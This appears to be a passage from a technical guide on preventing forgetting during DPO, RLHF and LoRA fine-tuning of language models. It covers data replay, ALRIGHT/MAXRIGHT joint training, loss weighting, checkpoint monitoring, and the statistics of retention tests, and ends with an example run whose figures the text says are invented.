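The new term is the log-probability that the model gives to text from GPT-3's pretraining data, and γ sets its weight. For every answer that the reward model scored, the trainer also processed eight pretraining examples. It computed the two gradients one after the other, multiplied the pretraining gradient by γ = 27.8, added them together and took a single step. OpenAI trained all the weights. These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

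| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (F1) | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing recovered about three-quarters of the lost performance on translation and DROP and all of it on the other three tests, and raters liked the answers about as much as before. The recovery was weaker when the prompts had no worked examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the PPO model 13.1 and the mixed model 15.2. The SFT model scored 15.8, so SFT probably caused most of that decline.

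Strengthening the KL penalty didn't work as well as mixing in general-purpose data. Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The reward fell sharply, and the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still didn't fully recover, even though the penalty in this experiment was for distance from GPT-3 itself. The penalty was computed only on the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers and were nearly all in English.

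Replay also had drawbacks. In the same small model, the scores recovered only when γ was at least 20, and larger values lowered the reward. When the researchers doubled the length of the run, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP fell slightly below GPT-3's level despite the mixing. Pretraining text may also bring back behaviors that the reward stage had removed. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 75.2% to 68.9% with mixing, although it rose with one of the other two prompts OpenAI tried.

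### How replay changes a step

In the earlier projection example, the preference gradient, (−3, 4), conflicts with the gradient of an old ability, (1, 0). If that ability is translation, adding the translation loss with weight γ makes the combined gradient (γ − 3, 4). The harm to translation falls by a third at γ = 1 and disappears at γ = 3. Above that, translation improves. If the preference gradient were (3, 4), following it would also improve translation. Replay would keep the part of the step that helps translation, whereas gradient projection would remove it.

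Replay does little at first because a model that translates well starts near the minimum of its translation loss, where the gradient is close to zero. The gradient grows as preference training pulls the model away, until the replay and preference gradients cancel out. γ therefore controls how much translation worsens before replay stops the decline. If the translation loss grows with the square of the distance from its minimum and the preference gradient stays constant, doubling γ halves the distance at which the gradients cancel and cuts the increase in translation loss to a quarter.

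### Why training in sequence can fail

Fernando and colleagues prove that, for some data, training on two objectives in sequence leaves a gap that more steps don't close. Their proof uses one preference pair, one SFT example and a model with a single trainable number, θ. Lowering θ makes the chosen answer more likely, and raising it makes the SFT answer more likely. If the two losses count equally, the best compromise is θ = −5, where each loss is 2.58.

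DPO runs first and pushes θ far below −5. SFT then runs for the same number of steps and pushes θ back up to zero or higher, where the two losses average at least 2.85. Making both stages longer makes this worse, because SFT runs last and moves θ further past the compromise between the two losses.

This result shows only that such a case exists. Fernando and colleagues chose the two examples to conflict and proved the theorem only for DPO followed by SFT, with equal numbers of steps. In their mathematical model, training also changes only the weights that turn fixed features into probabilities, which is not how a LoRA adapter normally works.

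Most teams run SFT first. If the same example is run in that order, with the SFT model as the reference, β = 1 and the same learning rate in both stages, DPO returns θ exactly to its value before SFT, and the model loses everything SFT taught it. Real SFT and preference datasets conflict less than those in this example. Fernando and colleagues compared their own SFT and preference data and found some similar prompts whose answers had almost nothing in common, but they consider this evidence of conflict inconclusive.

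### ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT

Fernando and colleagues propose two ways of training on both objectives at once. In ALRIGHT, the trainer picks an objective at random at every step. It takes a batch of preference pairs with probability λ and a batch of SFT examples otherwise. On average, the steps follow the gradient of

λ L_DPO + (1 − λ) L_SFT

For the same simplified kind of model, they prove that the distance from the best compromise shrinks at least as fast as (log T)/√T, where T is the number of steps. Going from 1,000 steps to 100,000 reduces this upper bound by a factor of about six.

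At each step, MAXRIGHT trains on the objective with the larger weighted gap between its current loss and its optimal loss. Suppose λ = 0.5, the DPO loss is 0.60 and could reach 0.40, and the SFT loss is 1.50 and could reach 1.00. The weighted gaps are 0.10 and 0.25, so the next step uses SFT data. The team first has to train on each objective separately to find the two optimal losses, which adds two runs. Computing both current losses at every step also takes a lot of compute, so the practical version computes them only about every ten steps. When Fernando and colleagues computed them every 1,000 steps, the model swung back and forth between the objectives.

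### What the LoRA runs found

These experiments are unusually relevant because both the SFT and the DPO used LoRA. For Llama-3-8B, Fernando and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters (α = 16) on the query and value matrices of the attention layers, for up to four epochs at a learning rate of 0.00005. The SFT data was 24,000 instructions with answers written by GPT-4, and the preference data was 6,000 pairs from RM-HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences.

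The sequential runs did SFT first and split the four epochs between the stages. The joint runs used λ = 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Each cell gives accuracy on MMLU, then the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to the dataset's chosen answer:

| Method | Three parts SFT, one part DPO | Equal parts | One part SFT, three parts DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | 73.2 / 57.2 | 72.8 / 65.6 | 72.7 / 59.4 |
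| Both losses at every step | 73.5 / 81.9 | 73.4 / 84.2 | 72.3 / 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 / 88.3 | 72.7 / 85.8 | 75.5 / 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 / 86.6 | 73.4 / 86.1 | 74.2 / 83.8 |

According to the paper's summary, ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT consistently beat the baselines on MMLU, but its table includes exceptions. ALRIGHT scored slightly below the sequential run with equal parts, and MAXRIGHT scored below it with mostly SFT. The table has no error bars, and the MMLU differences are small enough that another random seed might reverse some of them. It also omits the starting model's scores, so readers can't tell whether any run forgot what the model knew before SFT.

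The difference in win rates, 18 to 31 points, is too large to dismiss as noise, but it may come more from keeping the SFT style than from learning the preferences. In similar experiments on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the sequential runs reached a lower DPO loss than the joint ones, so they had learned the preference pairs better, as one would expect when DPO comes last.

The sample answers suggest that the sequential models had lost the fuller style of the GPT-4 answers in the SFT data. Asked what goes in a tackle box, one replied, "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks. And maybe a worm." The jointly trained models wrote full paragraphs, much like GPT-4's. The sequential models did lose some of what they learned in SFT, but Fernando and colleagues don't correct the win rates for answer length.

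The comparison also favoured joint training because the joint runs could stop once they reached a level set by an earlier ALRIGHT run, while the sequential runs had no stopping rule. A shorter or gentler DPO stage might have kept more of the SFT style without any replay.

Computing both losses at every step increased running time by up to 58% on Llama, while ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT added very little. A team that already has an SFT model can use ALRIGHT as a form of replay by training on its old SFT examples every fifth step, say.

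### Can 1% be enough?

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, recommend a far smaller share than InstructGPT's eight replay examples per answer. They pretrained language models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then trained all the weights to predict text from one of 12 specialised collections. They drew 0% to 5% of the data for this second stage from the original pretraining set. As little as 1% prevented most of the forgetting without raising the loss on the specialised text.

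They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text, and fitted it with a formula of the form

E + C D^b / ( (1 + kp) N )^a

Here D is the number of specialised tokens available, N is the number of parameters and p is the share of pretraining data. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each collection. Small models with a lot of new text forget the most. The constant k measures how effective replay is, and the formula implies that this much of the forgetting remains, leaving E aside:

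| Specialised text | 0.1% replay | 1% replay | 5% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 18% | 4% | 1% |
| Scientific papers | 73% | 25% | 8% |
| Wikipedia | 87% | 49% | 24% |

Replay helped most when training on the mathematics problems, which are very unlike ordinary web text and caused severe forgetting. Training on Wikipedia caused less forgetting to begin with, and about half of it remained with 1% replay.

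E is about 0.05 for nearly every collection. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which was higher than at the end of pretraining, so even training only on pretraining text would have made the model slightly worse. More replay therefore can't fully make up for a learning rate that is too high.

In one run with 1% replay, the model had seen only about 600,000 pretraining tokens when it reached its best loss on the specialised text, so a small store of pretraining text is enough for a run that short. In longer runs, the model trained on the same few tokens many times, began to memorise them, and forgot more of the rest of the pretraining data.

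Applying the 1% rule to preference training would be risky. Both losses in these experiments were ordinary next-token losses, and the experiments used no adapters, preference pairs or rewards. Bethune and colleagues also report results from the point where the model's loss on new specialised text was lowest, before further training could do more harm. They measure forgetting by the loss on web text, which wouldn't show whether a model had stopped returning answers in JSON.

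### General preference pairs

The simplest kind of replay for DPO is to add general-purpose preference pairs to the dataset, which doesn't require changing the loss. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) did this in *Style-Debiased DPO*, where they used preference training to help models recall facts learned from new documents. They trained all the weights rather than a LoRA adapter. In their reported settings, half of the preference data was general helpfulness pairs from the public dataset HH-RLHF.

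The actual share of general data was sometimes much lower. Both main experiments used the same 43,835 general pairs, which made up 45% of the data in the first experiment, on questions about stories. They made up only 10% in the second, on facts that change over time, because that experiment had 387,287 pairs of its own.

Average scores on six general tests fell by 0.8 points during the preference stage of the first experiment and by 1.3 points in the second. The second run was also more than four times as long and used a different learning rate, so these results don't show that a larger share of replay prevented forgetting. Yamamoto and Kawahara say that replay contributed to the stability but that they didn't isolate its effect. In the story experiment, the models that moved furthest from their starting point lost the most general ability. The one DPO run that lost almost no general ability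 also barely changed in accuracy on the stories.

Continued pretraining on the new documents, the stage before preference training, did much more damage. It lowered the average by 6.3 points in the first experiment, although its settings included 10% replay. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.6% to 53.1%. Either the share of replay data was too small or the data lacked the material needed to preserve the model's mathematical ability.

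General pairs used as replay also don't hold the model's existing behaviour in place. DPO updates the model even on pairs it already ranks correctly, so the pairs change its answers to general prompts from the first step. That may be welcome if the pairs reward something the team wants.

### The model's own answers

SFT on answers written by the starting model keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. Suppose the starting model answers a French question with "oui" 70% of the time and "non" 30% of the time, and the team uses a large sample of these answers for SFT. At first, each "oui" in the sample raises the score of "oui" by 0.3 units and each "non" lowers it by 0.7. The average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, so the model stays at 70%. If preference training moves "oui" to 90%, each "oui" in the sample raises the score by only 0.1 and each "non" lowers it by 0.9. The average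 change is then 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = −0.2, which moves the model back towards 70%.

Training on the starting model's own answers works like a KL penalty on prompts the team chooses, except that it averages over the starting model's answers instead of the trained model's. It works only if the team samples at the model's normal temperature and keeps all the answers. If the team discards every "non", the remaining examples push the probability of "oui" towards 100%. This may help explain why SFT on the starting model's own answers caused severe forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*. Those answers were a filtered set meant to teach a new task, and they included no examples of the abilities the model lost.

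In *Forgetting in Language Models*, small models wrote replay text without a prompt, and adding this text to later training eliminated forgetting in a toy experiment where they learned one task after another. A chat model may seldom translate French or return JSON when it writes without a prompt, so a team would do better to supply prompts for the abilities it wants to preserve.

The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting Nemotron 3 Super, an open model whose post-training data is public. The developers mixed some of that data with answers from the unmodified model, which they could steer towards chat, instruction following and reasoning. *InstructReplay* (2026) also uses replay to preserve general behaviour, replaying assistant turns while a model learns new facts through supervised training. Neither work tests replay in preference training.

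*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) added models' own previously rewarded answers to their GRPO training. This reduced the permanent loss of accuracy in mathematics and coding. The models were also more likely to solve a problem at least once in 128 attempts, which suggests that they kept more of their rarer methods. These gains were in the subjects that the reward targeted, so they don't show that such replay would protect an untargeted skill such as French.

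### Choosing a source

| Source | Best use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own SFT examples | Formats and skills that SFT taught | A small set may repeat often enough for the model to memorise it |
| Public instruction data | Broad coverage when the original data is missing | Other people or models wrote the answers, so it also teaches their style |
| Pretraining text | Facts, languages and general prediction | Developers seldom release it, and it doesn't teach a model to act as an assistant |
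| General preference pairs | Adding to DPO without changing the code | They change general behaviour instead of holding it still |
| The starting model's answers | Any ability for which the team can write prompts | They preserve the model's mistakes too |

For most LoRA runs, the best starting point is a mixture of SFT examples and the model's own answers. The SFT examples give the model correct answers in the required format, and its own answers cover abilities for which the team has prompts but no reference answers. If the team samples those answers from the original public model instead of the SFT version, training on them will push the model away from what it learned in SFT, as using the wrong reference model does.

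### Building a mixed batch

Consider the earlier DPO run with 60,000 pairs, 64 pairs to a batch and 938 steps. The team could keep all 64 pairs and add 16 replay examples to each batch, so that replay makes up 20% of the examples. If the model has to keep its French, its code and its JSON format, each batch might contain:

| Examples | Loss | Number per batch | Total over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
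| Preference pairs | DPO | 64 | 60,000 |
| French translations | SFT | 6 | 5,628 |
| Programming tasks | SFT | 4 | 3,752 |
| Answers in JSON | SFT | 4 | 3,752 |
| General chat | SFT | 2 | 1,876 |

When the share of replayed data is small, putting it at fixed places in the training order works better than drawing it at random. Bethune and colleagues drew each example from the pretraining data with probability p. With p = 1% and 64 examples in a batch, more than half of the batches would contain no replay. This may average out over a long run, but an ability covered by only a few examples could go untrained for many steps.

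The trainer can compute the gradient for the preference pairs, then the gradient for the replay examples, and add the two before updating the adapter, so it doesn't have to hold both losses in memory at once. InstructGPT's trainer worked this way. Fernando and colleagues object that a combined loss needs much more memory, but that applies mainly to code that adds the losses before computing any gradients.

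### Weighting losses of different sizes

Suppose that at some step the DPO loss averages 0.50 over the 64 pairs. The 16 replay examples contain 300 answer tokens each, or 4,800 in total, and their loss averages 0.80 per token. With γ = 0.5, the combined loss is

0.50 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.90

If the software sums the loss over each answer instead of averaging it, the replay loss is 300 × 0.80 = 240 per example. The same γ then makes the replay term 120, and the preference pairs hardly affect the update. To restore the balance, the team would need γ = 0.5/300, or about 0.0017. InstructGPT's value of 27.8 likewise doesn't carry over to software that scales the losses differently.

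The replay and preference losses can be equal without having equal influence on training. The loss on a translation, for example, may stay at 0.80 because French allows many good wordings, even when its gradient is close to zero. Setting the replay weight γ so that the two gradients have the same length at the first step is also a mistake, because the replay gradient is mostly sampling noise at that point. AdamW largely cancels changes in the overall size of the gradient, so a larger γ also leaves less of each step for the preferences.

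It is better to try several values of γ, such as 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and plot the replay loss separately on held-out examples. If this loss climbs throughout the run, γ is too small. If it stays flat but the target score hardly improves, γ is probably too large. If the loss falls on the training examples but rises on the held-out ones, the model is memorising its replay data and needs more varied examples.

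Phan and colleagues try to avoid this tuning with RECAP, a method that mixes general data into reward training and adjusts the weights of the objectives as it runs. These adjustments don't depend on the size of each loss. RECAP preserved general knowledge in vision-language models and improved their reasoning scores. They tested it on reward optimisation with checkable answers and on SFT. They expect it to work for preference training too, but haven't tried it.

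### How large a share to use

Published replay shares range from 1% in Bethune and colleagues' experiments to eight-ninths of the examples in InstructGPT. None of these studies varied only the replay share in a preference or reward run with LoRA, so the 20% in the example is a starting point for a sweep.

The effect of the replay share depends on how the trainer combines the losses. If it averages each loss separately and then applies γ, going from 16 replay examples to 32 makes the replay gradient less noisy and covers more material, but doesn't give replay more weight. In ALRIGHT, or any trainer that weights every example equally, a larger share does give replay more weight. A team that changes the share and γ together won't know which change helped.

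The team could run the same DPO training with 0, 4, 16 and 64 replay examples per batch, keeping the 64 preference pairs and γ the same. It should then compare checkpoints that have reached the same target score and choose the smallest number of replay examples that keeps every retention test within its limit. The run without replay is essential because replay may do nothing for the ability the team wants to protect. In *CapTrack*, removing general-purpose data made some abilities worse and others better.

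The amount of SFT data also limits how much can be mixed in. Including 16 SFT examples in each batch for 938 steps takes 15,008 examples, so a team with only 3,000 would repeat each one about five times. It could instead include fewer SFT examples in each batch, or make up the difference with the starting model's answers to new prompts.

### Abilities that the replay data leaves out

One objection to replay is that it protects only the abilities covered by the replay data. Replaying French and code does nothing directly for Swahili or medical knowledge, and a team can't list everything a language model is able to do. Yamamoto and Kawahara's second experiment is consistent with this concern. It replayed general chat pairs, and accuracy on school mathematics fell by 4.4 points during the preference stage, compared with 1.3 points on average.

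Replay can help to preserve some abilities that the replayed examples don't cover, because related abilities use overlapping weights. Training on French, for example, may help to preserve Spanish. Bethune and colleagues replayed only a tiny sample of the original pretraining text, yet this kept down the loss on other text from the same broad collection. This is a reason to vary the replay data, but when the number of replay examples is limited, more variety leaves fewer for each ability. If Swahili makes up one in a thousand examples of a general dataset, 15,008 random draws will include about 15 Swahili examples, or one every 63 steps.

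A sensible compromise is to reserve part of the general-purpose data for the abilities that users depend on and draw the rest from as broad a source as possible. The learning rate and the KL penalty then have to limit the damage to other abilities. Another option is to average the trained weights with the starting weights, which requires no examples of the old abilities.

The team should remove every retention-test question from the replay data, since otherwise a good score may only show that the model has memorised the answers. It should also keep at least one test on a subject that the replay data leaves out. For example, if the replay data includes French but not Spanish, a Spanish test will show whether replay also protects abilities it doesn't cover. If the French score holds steady but the Spanish score drops, the team can add Spanish examples or lower the learning rate. It should also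 assume that the model has got worse at other languages it hasn't been tested on.

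## Testing during training and deciding when to stop

A training run can reach an excellent score on its target and still damage the model. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) used SFT, apparently on all the weights, to teach a model chemistry and then to use software tools. One run finished with 64% accuracy on the tools and would have looked successful if that were the only test, but the model had badly forgotten its chemistry. When they lowered the learning rate and batch size for the tool stage, the model learned both. To catch this kind of loss in a preference or reward run, a team has to test both target performance and retention during training.

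### Why the training log can't show forgetting

The loss, the reward and the preference accuracy are all computed on the training prompts or on held-out prompts of the same kind. If those prompts contain no French, none of the three can show that the model's French has got worse. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, for example, translation quality kept declining while the reward rose.

Preference accuracy is also easy to misread. TRL logs it as `rewards/accuracies`, which Hugging Face defines as the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. That reward measures how an answer's log-probability has changed since training began. Suppose the chosen answer starts with a log-probability of −100 and the rejected answer with −60, and training moves them to −101 and −70. The pair now counts as correct, although the rejected answer is still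 far more likely than the chosen one, and the chosen one is less likely than it was before training.

The checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out preference pairs isn't reliably the best one, even for the target task. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained rank-16 LoRA adapters with DPO and scored the models after every epoch on 805 chat prompts. The win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss did not have the best win rate. When turned on, the `load_best_model_at_end` option in TRL's trainer selects the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss by default, so a team should leave it off or base it on a better metric.

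The size of the weight change doesn't reliably warn of forgetting either. Joshi and colleagues measured it in several ways, along with the loss on the new task, and saw no noticeable difference between runs that forgot badly and runs that didn't. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives an example from an image model. Among runs within two points of the best accuracy on the new task, the one with the smallest weight change retained 23% of the model's earlier ability, while another retained 86%.

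### A procedure for two benchmarks

The simplest useful arrangement has one target test and one retention test:

1. Score the starting model on both tests and save every answer.
2. Write down the target score, the largest acceptable loss and the rule for choosing a checkpoint.
3. Split each test's questions into a monitoring set, a reserve set and a larger confirmation set.
4. During training, save the adapter at fixed intervals and run the monitoring set on each saved copy.
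5. Compare each copy's answers with the starting model's, question by question.
6. If the loss exceeds the limit, test the same copy on the reserve set. Stop the run if the reserve set shows it too.
7. When training ends, run the confirmation set on the one or two best checkpoints.

Scoring the starting model twice shows how much the results vary when the model hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this check and sets in advance how small a change has to be to count as no change.

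A written rule keeps the team from moving the limit after it sees an attractive win rate. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) gives a good example. The researchers trained a robot-control model with a rank-32 LoRA adapter to stop performing certain tasks. A checkpoint qualified if it succeeded at those tasks at most 10% of the time and its success rate on other tasks had fallen by at most ten points. The researchers chose the qualifying checkpoint with the highest success rate on other tasks, taking the earlier one in a tie, and only then ran the held-out tests.

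Joshi and colleagues maximised the gain on the new task while limiting average forgetting across nine kinds of ability to 2 or 3 points. A small change in this limit can matter a great deal. When they trained a model on bar-exam questions with a method that learns from the model's own answers, the best gain rose from 8.6 points under the 2-point limit to 18.5 under the 3-point limit. Ordinary SFT gained 7.3 points under either. A team could therefore decide before the run how much extra gain would justify a slightly larger loss.

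The first test should come early, after perhaps 50 steps. In the chemistry and tools experiment, severe forgetting began early in training, and Joshi and colleagues conclude that fewer epochs wouldn't have prevented it.

Regularly testing the win rate during training seems practical, although Barla and colleagues say nobody can monitor it. In their own experiments, generating and judging answers to all 805 prompts took about 30 minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model, even with a slower sampling method than ordinary DPO needs, while an epoch of training took 3.6 hours. A team with a spare GPU can use it to test saved adapters without pausing the run.

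Storage is rarely a reason to delete checkpoints, since a rank-16 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model is about 80 megabytes. A team that might resume training also has to save the optimiser's state, which is larger. Hosted services save checkpoints on their own schedules. Fireworks AI, for example, saves LoRA runs at the end of each epoch and about every 30 minutes in between, so a one-epoch run that takes 25 minutes would leave only the final model.

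### What published runs report

Published runs seldom include both target and retention scores from during training. Barla and colleagues tracked only target scores. Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines experiments compares only the training reward of LoRA and full fine-tuning. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, tested general abilities only before and after supervised training of a quantised adapter. The model lost 2.6 points on MMLU and 1.5 on GSM8K. Chargeishvili takes this as confirmation that the method doesn't cause catastrophic forgetting, but a team with a 2-point limit on MMLU loss would have rejected the model. Without checkpoint scores, the team couldn't tell whether stopping earlier would have helped.

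*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. Both methods trained a model on four tasks in turn, and the researchers ran MMLU and IFEval after each. With evolution strategies, held-out accuracy fell at every stage, from 77.5% to 73.8% overall, but never by more than 1.6 points in a single stage. A team that allowed a drop of up to 2 points from the previous checkpoint would have approved all four stages, so teams should always compare checkpoints with the starting model instead.

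### How much of a fall is noise

Suppose the retention test has 1,000 French sentences and the starting model translates 70% of them acceptably. A different 1,000 sentences of the same kind would give a slightly different score. The standard error, which is the typical size of this sampling error, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145

or a little over 1.4 points. If the team treats the scores before and after training as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 2 points. A fall from 70% to 68% would then be indistinguishable from noise.

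But both models translated the same sentences, and most of their answers will agree. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the error from the differences on each question. If w answers turn from right to wrong and g turn from wrong to right, out of n, the paired standard error is

√( (w + g)/n − ((w − g)/n)² ) / √n

When 60 answers turn wrong and 40 turn right, the score falls by 2 points, and the standard error of that fall is √(0.100 − 0.0004) / √1,000 ≈ 0.010, or 1 point. The paired comparison halves the error without adding questions. If the team hasn't saved individual answers, it can use a rule of thumb that Wang (2025) drew from comparisons of many models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. The paired standard error is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, here 1.4 points. Two checkpoints from one run are usually more alike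 than two unrelated models, so their paired error tends to be smaller.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. The MGSM benchmark translates the same 250 problems into ten languages, so a model that can't solve a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, where many questions share a passage, it tripled. When questions are related like this, the calculation has to treat each problem or passage as a unit. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, does this from a table of individual results and estimates how many questions a test needs.

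Randomness in the model's answers also adds noise. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, removes this noise. *CapTrack* did this, but Miller advises against it. A model that gets a question right 55% of the time before training and 45% afterwards has changed only slightly, but at temperature zero its answer could flip from right to wrong. It is better to test at the temperature users will get and average several answers to each question. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, averaging four answers to each question halves the variance of the score. Even an unlimited number of answers would remove only two-thirds of the variance, so reducing it further requires more questions.

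### What this means for a 1-point limit

A fall of 2 points with a standard error of 1 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 4 points. The model has probably lost some ability, but the test can't show whether the loss exceeds a 1-point limit.

Showing with 95% confidence that a model is within the limit is even harder, because the measured fall plus 1.64 standard errors has to stay below the limit. If the standard error and the limit are both 1 point, a checkpoint passes only if its score has risen by more than 0.64 points, so a model that forgot nothing would usually fail.

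Suppose the model has really lost nothing, 10% of its answers change anyway, and the team wants an 80% chance of confirming that the loss is within the limit. It needs about this many questions:

| Largest acceptable loss | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,200 |
| 2 points | 1,550 |
| 3 points | 690 |

In a similar case, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions, though the correlation he assumes should give about 730. A 1,000-question monitoring set is therefore adequate for a 3-point limit, but a team that needs a 1-point limit has to find several thousand questions. For some abilities, that many questions aren't available. The tool-use test that Joshi and colleagues ran has 97 questions, which is enough to detect only a very large drop. Because there were so few, they used all of them both to select models and to report results.

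### Many tests at many checkpoints

Each added test raises the chance that noise alone will cause a checkpoint to be rejected. If a retention test has a standard error of 1 point, a checkpoint that has lost nothing has a 16% chance of showing a fall of more than 1 point. With eight such tests, if they are independent, the chance of at least one such fall is 75%, so a team using a 1-point limit would reject three out of four harmless checkpoints. With a 3-point limit, it would reject about 1% of them.

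Requiring a second failure on the reserve questions also reduces the chance of rejecting the harmless checkpoint under the 1-point rule, from 75% to 18%. The second test needs new questions because reusing the old ones would repeat any bad luck in how they were chosen. Wang criticizes training curves for the same reason. Every point on a curve comes from the same questions, so a smooth curve can look more certain than it is.

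Averaging neighbouring checkpoints helps when the noise comes mainly from randomness in the model's answers. Wang compared two training runs on 500 programming problems. The difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors with one checkpoint from each, and 3.5 with each question's results averaged over five consecutive checkpoints. Averaging can show that a run is forgetting, but it makes it harder to tell when the forgetting became serious.

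Averaging across different abilities is riskier because it can hide a large loss in one of them. *CFA* (2026), which studies forgetting after reward training, instead reports a "worst-k curve", which shows the change on the most damaged test, then the average change on the two most damaged, and so on up to the full set. The left end of the curve reveals a collapse in a single ability, but it also exaggerates small losses, because the worst of several noisy results tends to be one that noise has lowered. With eight tests and a standard error of 1 point, the worst one will show a fall of about 1.4 points on average even if the model has lost nothing.

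A team can save time by monitoring only a few tests. Joshi and colleagues found that three tests (MMLU, one of mathematics and one of refusing harmful prompts) led them to the same settings as their full suite of nine abilities. They checked this on two tasks that they hadn't used to pick the three tests. Most of their retention scores rose and fell together, but in *CapTrack* most pairs of measures were only weakly correlated, possibly because Joshi and colleagues included runs with very high learning rates, in which many abilities collapsed at once. Three tests may be enough to catch a collapse, but the final candidates still need the full set of tests.

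At least one of the monitoring tests should make the model write its answers. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, most of the loss was in code, mathematics, instruction following and safety, where the model had to generate text, while scores on fixed-option tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag stayed comparatively stable. Teams may be tempted to monitor only fixed-option tests because they are quick and take little compute.

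### Choosing and judging on the same questions

A checkpoint can score highest by chance. If six checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent standard errors of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.3 points too high on average. When checkpoints are tested on the same questions, their errors are partly correlated, so the bias is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the gain from choosing a checkpoint by its test accuracy in 75 supervised runs, most of them on mathematics. They trained LoRA adapters and, in some runs, all of a model's weights instead. They split each test in half, chose the checkpoint with the best accuracy on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used for choosing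 it, but only 0.05 points better on the other half, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave models that scored 0.76 points worse than the last checkpoint. Choosing by accuracy on separate validation questions worked better. Using about 300 of these questions instead of 32 added 0.3 points, but the chosen checkpoints still weren't measurably better than the last ones.

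Saving checkpoints can still be useful, because Chang and colleagues looked only at accuracy on the tasks being trained, where scores had mostly levelled off and the remaining differences were largely noise. Retention scores can fall steadily through a run, as they did with evolution strategies, and an earlier checkpoint is then really better. Choosing that checkpoint still introduces the same bias, so the loss that a team reports should come from questions that weren't used to make the choice.

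### A worked run

The figures in this example are invented. A team trains an adapter with DPO on 60,000 pairs and plans two epochs, or 1,876 steps. It wants the trained model to win at least 60% of comparisons with the starting model, and will accept a drop of up to 3 percentage points in the share of French sentences translated acceptably. The monitoring sets have 1,000 chat prompts and 1,000 French sentences, of which the starting model translates 70.0% acceptably.

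| Step | Win rate | French | Turned wrong / right | Fall (standard error) | Upper limit of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.0% | 70.3% | 12 / 15 | −0.3 (0.5) | 0.6 |
| 150 | 56.5% | 69.8% | 24 / 22 | 0.2 (0.7) | 1.3 |
| 300 | 61.5% | 69.0% | 40 / 30 | 1.0 (0.8) | 2.4 |
| 450 | 63.5% | 68.0% | 60 / 40 | 2.0 (1.0) | 3.6 |
| 600 | 63.0% | 66.5% | 80 / 45 | 3.5 (1.1) | 5.3 |
| 750 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 105 / 50 | 5.5 (1.2) | 7.5 |

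The last column adds 1.64 standard errors to the measured fall.

At step 600 the measured fall first exceeds 3 points, so the team translates the 1,000 reserve sentences with that checkpoint while training continues. The fall on the reserve set is 3.9 points. By then the run has reached step 750, and the team stops it there, with 1,126 of the planned steps unused. The delay wastes some computation but doesn't reduce quality, because every earlier adapter is still on disk.

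The team then discards any checkpoint that another one beats on both scores. This removes step 600, because step 450 has a higher win rate and better French. The difference in win rate is well within the noise, but the team loses nothing by dropping a checkpoint that has forgotten more for no visible gain. Each of the other five offers a different trade-off. Steps 50 and 150 miss the target and step 750 is clearly over the limit, which leaves steps 300 and 450.

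Both go on to the confirmation sets of 2,000 new prompts and 6,000 new sentences:

| Step | Win rate | Fall in French (standard error) | Upper limit of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60.9% | 1.3 (0.3) | 1.9 |
| 450 | 62.8% | 2.5 (0.4) | 3.2 |

The team releases the checkpoint from step 300. The loss at step 450 is probably below 3 points, but the rule requires 95% confidence. If testing more questions had lowered the upper confidence limit for step 450 to 2.9 points, the two published rules would have selected different checkpoints. Joshi and colleagues' rule selects the checkpoint with the largest gain within the 3-point limit, which would have been step 450. The robot researchers' rule selects the checkpoint with the best retention among those that reach the target, which would still have been step 300.

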